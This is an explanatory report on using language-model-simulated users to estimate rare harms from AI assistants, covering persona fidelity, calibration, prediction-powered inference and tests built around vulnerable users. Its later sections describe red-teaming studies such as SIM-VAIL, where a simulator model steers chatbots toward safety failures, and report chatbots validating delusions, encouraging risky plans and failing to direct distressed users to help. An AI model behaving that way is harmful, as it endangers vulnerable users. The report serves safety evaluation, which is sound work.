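The table shows how much the extra persona detail adds in the mega-study. The first two results columns come from Peng and colleagues, and the last comes from Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the same experiment at temperature zero.

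| Persona | Accuracy score | Correlation with real answers | Deviations explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

The full record doubled the share of deviations explained, but it left more than 95% unexplained and hardly changed the accuracy score. The twins' answers also stayed close to the model's defaults. On average, they differed from an empty persona's answers by 17.5% of the answer scale and from the real people's answers by 25.2%. They were closest to the answers of personas with only demographic facts.

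The personas seem to lack some of the relevant information, and the language model seems not to use all the information they do contain. A simple statistical model explained 15.35% of the deviations from the Twin-2K-500 records, though it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question. The records therefore contain more information than the language model used, but even the statistical model explained only a quarter of the stable signal.

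The topics a record covers matter more than its length. On ten questions about government policies, the language model's predictions of people's reactions to the particular question accounted for 13.4% of the variance. On 29 questions about other topics, they accounted for only 0.4%, although people's reactions to those questions were nearly as stable. By the same logic, 500 answers about money and personality may reveal almost nothing about how someone will react to a calorie target.

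Models also rely too heavily on the facts they are given. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès described each of 14,000 Europeans to two models and compared the models' answers with the people's own. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average for people of that description, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the answers of the individual described. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact, the next one took its place on 13 of 15 questions. More detail can therefore make a simulated person a purer example of a type without making her more like the real individual.

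### How much of the 85% is knowledge of the person?

Normalized scores, like other accuracy scores, give credit for predictions that ignore the individual, so a score of 85% does not mean that a simulation captures 85% of what distinguishes one person from another. In the Twin-2K-500 survey, Ahn and colleagues calculated that predicting the average human answer for everyone reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model reached 89.0%.

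They did not recalculate the score for Park and colleagues' data, but the newer analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 includes a similar comparison. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy.

| Source of the predictions | Correct answers | Normalized score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
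| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer would be correct 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of people's own score of 79.5%. A fairer scale for knowledge of the individual therefore runs from 59.3% to 79.5%. Demographics cover about 5% of that range, interviews 50%, and interviews with surveys 67%.

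So the 85% is flattering, but interviews do help, and by more than the mega-study would suggest. One likely reason is that the interviews covered much of the same ground as the survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. They warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost for a study of exercise. Three of them co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, although they designed the study before founding the company.

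### When a backstory makes things worse

When real detail is scarce, a developer might ask a model to invent some. In Özkan's survey test, telling the model to play a character with a backstory lowered fidelity by 10 to 11 points and cut the SD ratio from around 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.37. The backstory's format made no difference. Özkan thinks the instruction makes the model act a role at the expense of predicting the person's answers.

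A backstory did help in one case. Özkan measured how much more often simulated travellers bought a meal on a long flight than on a short one. With plain personas, the difference was 35 percentage points for a Qwen model and 42 for a Gemma model, but only 10 for GLM-5.2. Adding a backstory improved GLM's response to flight length and worsened that of the other two. He suggests that a backstory helps a model that uses its context poorly and hinders one that uses it well. This rule is tentative because it rests on three models, with no human travellers for comparison.

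Invented detail can also shift the whole population in one direction. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with personas drawn from census data and had language models add progressively more detail. In a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election, the plain census personas came closest to the real result, while those with the most invented detail voted Democratic in every state. The descriptions also became more positive as the models added to them. This is a problem for safety testing, because a model that fills in the lives of 1,000 dieters may produce 1,000 people who are coping well.

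Other results are mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that free-text personas brought some models closer to human data and moved others further away. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, detailed personas had much the same design preferences as featureless ones. However, Ahn and colleagues cite *Anamnesis* as bringing the distribution of opinions closer to the human one than ordinary personas do. Its stories come from base models, which produce more varied output than assistants. This could explain why these stories help while other invented backstories do harm, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

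### The fact that makes someone vulnerable

To capture a rare harm, a persona has to include the fact that puts the person in danger, or something very close to it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users of the diet assistant has an eating disorder. If a persona describes a young woman, the chance might rise to 1 in 200. If it adds that she weighs herself every morning and has failed three diets, the chance might be 1 in 10. Even then, she probably doesn't have an eating disorder, so a model that always plays the most likely case will play a healthy dieter. Given ten women who fit this description, it will play all ten as healthy, including the one who is ill.

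The model could instead assign an eating disorder at random to one in ten of these women, but the correct rate would have to come from somewhere other than the persona.

People may not volunteer the decisive fact, either because they are ashamed of it or because they don't know it, like someone who has yet to have a first episode of psychosis. Disclosure may not be enough either, since the facts users said they would mention did not close the safety gap that Kempermann and colleagues measured. The mega-study's twins also did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Their answers correlated less closely with people's and seemed skewed toward the acceptable one. A twin of someone who hides her eating disorder might therefore be even less likely than she is to disclose it.

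Some persona collections exclude vulnerable people by design. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) invented 743,010 users. They consider it unethical to simulate minors, so the users are all aged 18 to 80, which excludes, for example, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. They also had a model screen the profiles for coherence and plausibility. Greco and colleagues warn that such quality checks can remove rare cases along with bad ones, and recommend inspecting the rejected records too.

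Stating the vulnerability explicitly creates the opposite risk, because models exaggerate the traits in their personas. Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that simulators told to be an angry customer, for instance, went to unnatural extremes and even wrote stage directions such as "sniffling". Suppose that 10 of 1,000 personas have an eating disorder and the calorie target would harm one in ten such people. If all ten react badly in the simulation, it overstates the harm tenfold. The developer learns that the danger exists, but can't estimate its frequency from the result.

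### Who supplies the data

Grounded personas can represent only the kinds of people who supplied the data. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes one of the leading American survey panels. In June 2026, 86% of the members approached completed the survey, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or later dropped out. A low rate doesn't prove that the answers are biased, but the people who took part could differ a lot from those who didn't.

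Long interviews require more of participants, who in Park and colleagues' study had to speak English, talk for two hours, complete surveys and games, and return two weeks later. They received $60 for the interview and the first round of questions. The researchers set quotas for age, race, education and other traits, but only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Someone in the middle of a manic episode or a severe depression seems even less likely to complete the study, though how much less likely is unknown.

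Even with perfect recruitment, a sample of this size has about an even chance of including nobody from a vulnerable group that makes up 0.07% of the population. If such people are a third as likely to take part as everyone else, the chance of missing them all rises to 78%. Researchers often correct a sample by giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups, such as people with little education. But weighting only changes how much each participant counts, so it can't add people in crisis if none took part.

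Richer data can improve predictions for underrepresented people who do take part. The mega-study's twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In Park and colleagues' study, demographic personas had a gap of 6.9 percentage points between the education groups they predicted best and worst. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the gap to 2.7 points.

Chat logs may reach people who would never agree to an interview, but they have their own filters. *Synthia* found that Bluesky users with fewer than 100 posts in two years gave the model too little to work with. Zhu, Tan and colleagues began with 3.2 million conversations and kept 21,637, all in English and at least three turns long. Their profiles also describe a user's average behaviour across conversations. If a woman discussed recipes in 20 chats and wrote in desperation about her weight in one, her profile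 would mostly describe an interest in cooking.

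## Can calibration to human data recover the rare cases?

Calibration can correct averages and common answers, sometimes with as few as 100 human responses. It can't recover a rare harm that those responses don't contain, and a sample of 100 people will include nobody from a 1-in-1,000 group about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on human answers can also make a simulated population more varied while making its members less like the people they represent.

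Distributional calibration adjusts simulated responses so that their overall distribution matches human data. A developer can do this by retraining the model, changing how much each persona counts, or combining several simulators. A related method leaves the simulation unchanged and corrects the estimate computed from it.

### Training a model on human answers

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes a common form of retraining. Each training example contains a survey question, a description of a group, and the share of that group who chose each answer. The model gives its own probability for each answer, and training adjusts the model to reduce

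loss = sum over all answers of human share × ln(human share ÷ model's probability)

The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Rare answers have little influence on the loss because each term is multiplied by the human share. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 reports severe harm from the calorie target, and the model predicts 1 in 10,000. This tenfold error adds only 0.0014 to the loss. If a different question divides people evenly and the model predicts 53% to 47%, the loss is 0.0018, so fixing that small error would reduce the loss more.

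*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that this kind of training brings models closer to human survey answers. But the trained models generalized better to new countries than to new questions, and any question about how users will react to an untested product is new.

Conversations need a different target, because a real user could have replied in many ways. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score how hard it was to tell a simulated reply from the real user's, given that user's history. They trained the simulator to raise this score. However, the judge assesses individual replies, so a simulator might score well even if its users resemble one another too much.

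### Enough spread, but the wrong people in the tail

Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's median SD ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but Ahn and colleagues found that the model had become worse at telling people apart. Its predictions of how individuals react to particular questions accounted for 4.31% of the variation between people before fine-tuning and 1.71% afterwards. For a smaller model fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 survey, the share fell from 5.67% to 0.52%. Both models also became worse at predicting which questions get higher average answers.

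These are only two models, and Peng and colleagues trained theirs on individual answers rather than group distributions. Training on distributions might do less damage. But results on a third dataset, SocSci210, are also reason for caution. A model fine-tuned on 170 of its experiments explained 7.57% of the variation between people in those experiments, but only 0.73% in the other 40, less than the 1.77% GPT-4o-mini explained there without this training.

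A simulated population can have the full human spread and still have the wrong people in its tail, as when Hugo replaces Ana in the shuffled column of the table of ten dieters. This matters even to a developer who only wants to know how many people are harmed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real users come to severe harm, nearly all of them among the 20 with an eating disorder. A calibrated simulation that places ten severe cases at random has only an 18% chance of placing at least one among those 20. The simulated total is right for these users, but if the app later attracted ten times as many people with eating disorders, the real harm rate would rise sharply while the simulated rate stayed the same.

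### Reweighting simulated people

Reweighting leaves the simulated answers alone and changes which personas count, or how much. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), each persona's weight depends on its pattern of questionnaire answers:

weight = how common the pattern is among people ÷ how common it is among personas

The method ranks the personas by weight to select a promising subset. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at the lowest total distance, to fit this subset more closely to the human answers.

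In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) distinguish a simulation with the wrong mix of people from one whose people respond wrongly. Reweighting can fix only the first fault. If the simulation has too many young dieters, the developer can give each of them less weight. But this does not change how they respond, so if they like the calorie target more than real young dieters do, that error remains.

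Calibration can fix even the first fault only if the simulation includes some personas like the missing people. In the earlier illustration, harm begins 3 SDs above average vulnerability. If the SD ratio is 0.6, a persona at that threshold would have to count as about 1,800 people. But a simulation of 1,000 personas has only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of including anyone beyond the threshold.

Matching each answer separately also leaves many combinations of answers wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* adjusted simulated political opinions until the totals for every question matched a human survey. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 to 2.4 times as strongly correlated as people's, and reweighting the personas barely changed the overall error in the correlations.

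The researchers got closer by giving each persona lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than others in the same party. They compared methods at a setting where personas answered nearly as consistently as people do when asked twice. In the main test, the error in the correlations was 1.65 with quirks and 2.15 with the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. But the researchers drew the quirks from an assumed distribution, so to do the same for dieters, somebody would have to decide how common each dangerous quirk is.

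A developer can also take the frequencies from real conversations. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had a model compare small groups of real users asking for coding help and list how the users differed. The researchers counted how often each trait occurred in 600 conversations, drew sets of traits at similar frequencies, and had a simulator act them out. With GPT-5.5 as the simulator, the divergence from real users fell from 0.517 to 0.309, and the share of real behaviour clusters that contained at least one simulated user rose from 63% to 78%. Invented personas from a public collection made both figures slightly worse.

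This is a large gain, and all five simulators in the test improved. The method can also combine common traits in new ways, which may produce some unusual users. But it can't list a trait that is absent from its source, and 600 conversations have a 55% chance of missing a behaviour that 1 user in 1,000 shows.

### Mixing simulators

If two simulators miss different kinds of user, a mixture may miss fewer. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing at random which of two models would play the user in each conversation. Their best pair for coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Gemini alone had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, and the pair had 0.226. Two groups of real users diverge from each other by 0.028, so mixing removed about 9% of Gemini's divergence above that level.

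Combining models helps only if they behave differently. When the researchers combined Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves much like it, the divergence was 0.346, worse than the 0.297 for Gemma alone.

Mixing simulators can improve coverage, but it dilutes cases that only one of them produces. If one model simulates a desperate dieter in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other never does, an equal mixture includes her in 1 of every 2,000. Mixing also can't add cases that neither model produces.

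### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

The correction method, called prediction-powered inference, uses real people to measure the simulation's error and then subtracts it. The model predicts an answer for everyone in a large population, and a random sample of that population answers the question for real:

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

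Suppose the model predicts how 10,000 users would rate the calorie target, and its predictions average 6.0. The developer asks 100 of those users, and their real answers average 5.2. The model's predictions for the same 100 average 5.9, which is 0.7 too high, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 6.0 − 0.7 = 5.3. This is slightly above the sample's 5.2 because the model predicted that these 100 people would be a little less satisfied than users in general.

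A model that is always one point too high does no harm here, because the error cancels out. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain that the sample no longer has to measure all the variation in people's answers, only the part the model fails to predict. If the model explains a share R² of the variation, then roughly

effective sample size = real sample size ÷ (1 − R²)

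With an R² of 0.10, 100 human answers become as informative as about 111. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on earlier survey data increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12% on average, while language models increased it by less than 3%. Language models are more useful when no earlier data exist. On one health question, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

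*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested the correction with 100 human responses per question. One question asked what people had eaten in the past day, to estimate average calorie intake. The other two asked Americans about their standard of living and the Supreme Court. Four language models simulated the answers in four ways. The paper also tested a version of the formula that multiplies every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

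| How the models simulated people | Uncorrected | Corrected, full weight | Corrected, chosen weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on the same people's earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Personas with demographics only | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The last column supports the study's main claim that 100 responses bring the error down to about 5%, but most of that accuracy comes from the human answers. A weight of 0 would ignore the model and take the mean of the human answers, and the chosen weights averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. The simulation added about as much precision as 1 to 7 extra respondents on average, and 14 at best. At full weight, it made the estimates less precise than the 100 answers alone.

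Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human responses between fine-tuning and correction. On the calorie question, the error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using more for fine-tuning could make the estimate more precise but also more biased. They recommend using most responses for correction, or all of them for fine-tuning if the developer mainly wants a good simulator for follow-up questions.

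A developer with several questions must also decide, before anyone has answered, which ones to put to real people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a model's raw accuracy on a question doesn't show how much another human answer would help.

The correction fixes the average but not the individual simulated people. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted the simulated calorie intakes to fit the corrected average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A single shift corrects the estimates for a small group only if the model's error for that group is the same as for everyone else. If the model's estimates are 0.7 points too optimistic for users in general and 4 points too optimistic for those with eating disorders, the shift leaves the estimates for the second group 3.3 points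 too high.

### How many people a rare harm requires

The same formula can estimate a harm rate if each answer is 1 for a severely harmed user and 0 for everyone else. When a narrow simulation predicts 0 for every user, the formula reduces to the share harmed in the human sample, so the simulation contributes nothing to the estimate.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the sample has 100 people. There is a 90% chance that none of them is harmed, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise, at least one is harmed, and the estimate is at least ten times too high. The table shows how often larger random samples would contain no cases.

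| People in the sample | Chance of no case if harm affects 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no case if harm affects 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

Finding one case is much easier than estimating the rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 25,000 people to expect 25 cases, and the estimate would still typically be off by about a fifth.

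Statisticians have studied the same limit in forecasts of floods and other extremes. They grade forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecast that matches the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no such rule reliably separates forecasts with different tails, so a forecast can score almost as well as the true distribution and still be wrong about the extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) suggests that checking several rules at once might help.

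*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) objects that the scores aren't to blame, because a similar argument applies to ordinary quantities such as the variance. The problem is a shortage of data. A sample of n observations can't distinguish two models that differ only in a share ε of cases when n × ε is small. For 100 people and a 1-in-1,000 harm, n × ε is 0.1.

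To get around this, a developer has to assume something about how the tail relates to the rest of the data. For example, they can fit a curve to mild and moderate harm and extend it to severe harm. This could work if severe harm is a stronger form of mild harm, such as hunger that grows with the size of the calorie cut. It would fail if severe harm mostly comes from a separate cause, such as anorexia, that doesn't show up in the mild cases.

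A large sample can still mislead if the people who were harmed don't reply. A dieter who is in hospital, or who deleted the app in distress, is probably less likely to answer a follow-up survey. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which the chance of replying depended on the answer itself. Substantial bias remained after correction, and intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time.

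### Remembered answers

Calibration can look better than it is if the model has memorized the human data. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan tested whether a model's estimates of Turkish opinion came from reasoning about people. Changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while changing an irrelevant detail, as a placebo, moved it by 1.49 points. Because the irrelevant change had at least as large an effect, the first result is not evidence of reasoning.

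Özkan's election test shows how accurate a model can look when it recalls a known result. The individual personas had got the election badly wrong, but when asked directly for the vote shares, the model put only about 5% of the votes on the wrong party. The equivalent error in the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted was 9.5%. Özkan attributes the model's accuracy to memory, because the result was well known before the model's training ended.

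Asking a model whether it remembers a survey is a poor way to check whether it does. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) asked three models for the published figures from specific survey questions and allowed them to answer "unknown". The models declined all 180 times. But when the researchers pressed two of them to recall the figures, their estimates became more accurate, by 0.54 and 1.57 points. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak recall, which they can't rule out.

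The correction formula still works despite recall when the people in the sample answer a new question, because the formula measures the model's errors on that question. But if the model has already seen the sample's answers and not everyone else's, its errors on the sample will be unusually small, making the correction too small. So a developer can't use the same human answers for both fine-tuning and correction.

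The risk is greater for a developer who calibrates on old surveys and applies the result to a new product. If the model reproduces the old answers from its training data, its answers to those questions may already vary as much as the human ones and need no adjustment. The developer would then leave the simulated reactions to the calorie target unadjusted, even if they vary too little. A fairer test uses human answers collected after the model's training, as the Baltimore survey did.

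## Is it better to search for vulnerable users than to sample a typical population?

Searching for vulnerable users is better for finding out whether an assistant can do serious harm, and for comparing how two versions treat the people most at risk. It can't show how many users will be harmed, because the tester decides how many vulnerable personas to include. To estimate that number, the developer has to combine the test results with separate figures on how common such people are.

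### Spreading personas over the whole range

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it matters more for a simulated population to include every kind of response than to match how common each one is. In the earlier example, the calorie target harms only people more than two SDs above average in both discipline and anxiety. A sample of 1,000 typical users has only about a 40% chance of including one such person. If the developer instead spreads 1,000 personas evenly over both traits, from three SDs below average to three above, about 28 of them qualify. This population can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, because it exaggerates the group's share more than 50-fold, but it gives the developer about 28 chances to notice the harm.

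Telling a model to make its personas diverse produced much less spread than this, so the researchers optimised the program that writes the personas. The developer supplies a short description of a population, such as users of food delivery apps in London. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, expands it into two or three "diversity axes" and a questionnaire that measures them. For the diet assistant, the axes might be worry about weight and willingness to break rules.

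The program, called a Persona Generator, then works in two stages. First, a language model sketches the personas one after another and gives each a position on every axis. Then it expands all the sketches into full descriptions in parallel, which saves time. To check where each persona actually lies on the axes, a model answers the questionnaire as that persona. The population then gets six scores, including the share of possible positions it covers and the size of the largest gap.

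The researchers improved the generator with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Over 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the generator's prompts and how it chose positions. The search used 40 questionnaires, on subjects from sleep quality to village life in Japan, and the researchers used ten more as a final test. On those ten, the best generator covered 82% of the possible positions. Personas based on American demographic statistics covered 73%, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had redesigned for diversity covered 65%. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a small model, but running the finished generator takes little compute.

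The researchers then compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire that the search had never used. The last column shows how much the frequencies differ from the human ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Source of the personas | Human range covered | Personas within the human range | Mismatch in frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
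| Evolved generator | 62.9% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Generator redesigned by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 100% | 2.16 |
| American demographic statistics | 51.5% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Invented life memories | 44.0% | 100% | 3.73 |
| A name only | 28.1% | 100% | 5.03 |

The generator built for coverage also came closest to the human frequencies, and Paglieri and colleagues conclude that coverage and density matching don't conflict. That is true when the alternative is a collapsed population, because filling the empty parts of the range improves both. But if a simulation already covered the range, spreading its personas more evenly would worsen the density match by making extreme people far too common, as with the 28 disciplined and anxious dieters.

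A personality questionnaire doesn't measure harm. Two women can have the same personality scores even if only one has an eating disorder, and the 37% of the human range that the best generator missed may contain many of the people at risk. Paglieri and colleagues also ran a test closer to real behaviour, in which personas responded to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car. Ordinary personas stayed polite and cooperative, while the evolved ones reacted in more varied ways, including with open anger. A safety test needs this variety, but the evidence for it here is mainly the researchers' reading of the replies.

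The method also depends on which traits are listed as axes. If nobody lists the trait that makes the calorie target dangerous, nothing makes the generator vary it. Listing many traits doesn't solve the problem, because each added axis leaves fewer personas at any one combination of extremes. In the example with two traits, 1 persona in 36 is more than two SDs above average on both. With six traits, only about 1 in 47,000 would be that high on all of them. A developer who already knows which people to worry about can do better by describing them directly.

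### Tests built around vulnerable users

The most detailed of these tests is SIM-VAIL, from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, giving 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms, help with a risky action or glorify an extreme state of mind. The test ran three conversations between each profile and each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, 810 in total.

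Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, without asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behaviour on 13 measures of mental health risk. The main measure ran from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

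The chatbots behaved worst with users in psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. The user's goal also mattered, and its effect depended on the condition. Conversations with OCD users became much more worrying when those users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. One Claude model had played the users and another had judged the replies, so the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the best. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

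The risk rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users in mania or psychosis. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, for at least five more exchanges. Tests with only one question and one answer would miss this build-up.

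Two checks make the results more credible. In the first, psychologically healthy simulated users brought the same six wishes to the chatbots, and the chatbots' behaviour was significantly less worrying. In the second, 27 doctors rated a sample of single exchanges. They considered 80% of the simulated messages broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. Their safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated ones, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The automated judge therefore seems about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors often disagreed about which replies were dangerous.

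Other tests start from real cases. Archiwaranguprok and four co-authors took 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For every case, GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. The user's messages followed clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. Across four models, an automated judge found that 37% of replies made harm more likely. The models often missed early warning signs. Among replies that weren't neutral, 48% of those at the first stage of a crisis made matters worse, compared with 35% at the fourth, although the fourth stage didn't include the suicide scenarios. The researchers wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the user deteriorated whatever the assistant replied. The test therefore can't show whether a good early reply would have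 prevented the crisis.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, isolated the effect of delusion. They based 30 personas on 40 real cases and simulated each persona twice, once with a delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion. In 4,200 conversations with six models, the smaller open models often failed to act when a delusion was present. When distress was at its worst, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. When asked to assess the distress, the models rated it about equally in both versions, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this weakness. The study covers only three kinds of delusion, and delusions of persecution aren't among them.

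In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated user a network of symptoms instead of a list. For example, anxiety might stop a patient from talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes her more anxious. Some links start out hidden, and something the assistant says can activate them. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases. In long conversations with 42 of these users, GPT-4o was the riskiest of three assistants and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. For the diet assistant, a network could represent a woman who eats less after every compliment on her weight loss. With only a one-line description of her illness, the simulated user might or might not behave this way.

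### From one group to all users

None of these tests measures how often harm occurs. In SIM-VAIL, every profile had 27 conversations, so a manic user who wanted the chatbot to glorify mania counted as much as a depressed user who wanted reassurance. A sixth of the scenarios in Archiwaranguprok's test were about homicide. The 37% rate of harmful replies is an average over these chosen cases, and a different selection would have produced a different figure.

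A developer can repair this by estimating the harm in each group separately and then adding up the groups:

total harm = sum over all groups of (prevalence × conditional harm rate)

Suppose an assistant severely harms 20% of users in psychosis or mania, and a new version reduces this to 5%. These rates are invented, but OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of these conditions. If that is the group's true size, a million users would include 700 such people, and the new version would reduce the number of them harmed from 140 (0.014% of all users) to 35 (0.0035%).

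With 1,000 simulated members of the group, the developer would expect to see about 200 harmed under the old version and 50 under the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. Finding 1,000 members by sampling typical users at random would take about 1.4 million draws, if the simulation can produce such people at all.

The sum needs groups that don't overlap, or a user with both mania and an eating disorder would count twice. It must also include a group for everybody else, because a tiny rate of harm among the other 99.93% of users can outweigh a large one in the vulnerable group. Finally, the tests above score what the chatbot does, so the developer has to split the conditional harm rate in two:

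conditional harm rate = share who receive a dangerous reply × share of those who come to harm because of it

If 40% of the group receive a dangerous reply and half of those people come to harm, the harm rate is 20%. A simulation can estimate the 40% fairly directly, but the share who then come to harm depends on what real people do after they close the app, which we can only guess from a simulation.

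Any error in the prevalence changes the estimated total by the same factor, so if the group is twice as common as the developer thinks, the harm is twice the estimate. The new version is still better than the old one, because it reduces harm within the group fourfold at any prevalence. But when a change helps one group and hurts another, the wrong prevalence can make the worse version look better. For example, the new version might also be more cautious with everyone, and this might severely harm 1 in 10,000 of the other users, perhaps by discouraging them from taking advice they needed.

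| Prevalence of the vulnerable group | Harmed in the group, old version | Harmed in the group, new version | Change in total harm, including other users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.035% | 70 | 18 | 47 more |
| 0.07% | 140 | 35 | 5 fewer |
| 0.14% | 280 | 70 | 110 fewer |

All figures are per million users. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the new version is very slightly better overall. If the true prevalence is half that, the new version does more harm than the old one, and the mistake can't be found from the simulation because the prevalence comes from outside it. Dividing users into finer groups requires more of these outside estimates. Turning SIM-VAIL's results into a total would require knowing how common each of the 30 profiles is, including how many manic users want a chatbot to glorify their mania.

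### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Another approach is to estimate rare failures without knowing who is vulnerable. Extreme-value theory describes how the highest values in a sample grow as the sample grows. Engineers use this branch of statistics to predict floods larger than any on record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to queries, the messages users send to a model.

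The same query can produce a safe reply 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate p, the probability that a query produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the scores tend to follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test, then extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries. Suppose p is at least 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 1% of queries and at least 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. The line then predicts about 1 in 180 for the riskiest 0.01% and 1 in 49 for the riskiest 0.001%. A developer who tests 1,000 queries could thus anticipate a query expected only once in 100,000.

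In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve. The researchers assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, and didn't study what happens when they don't.

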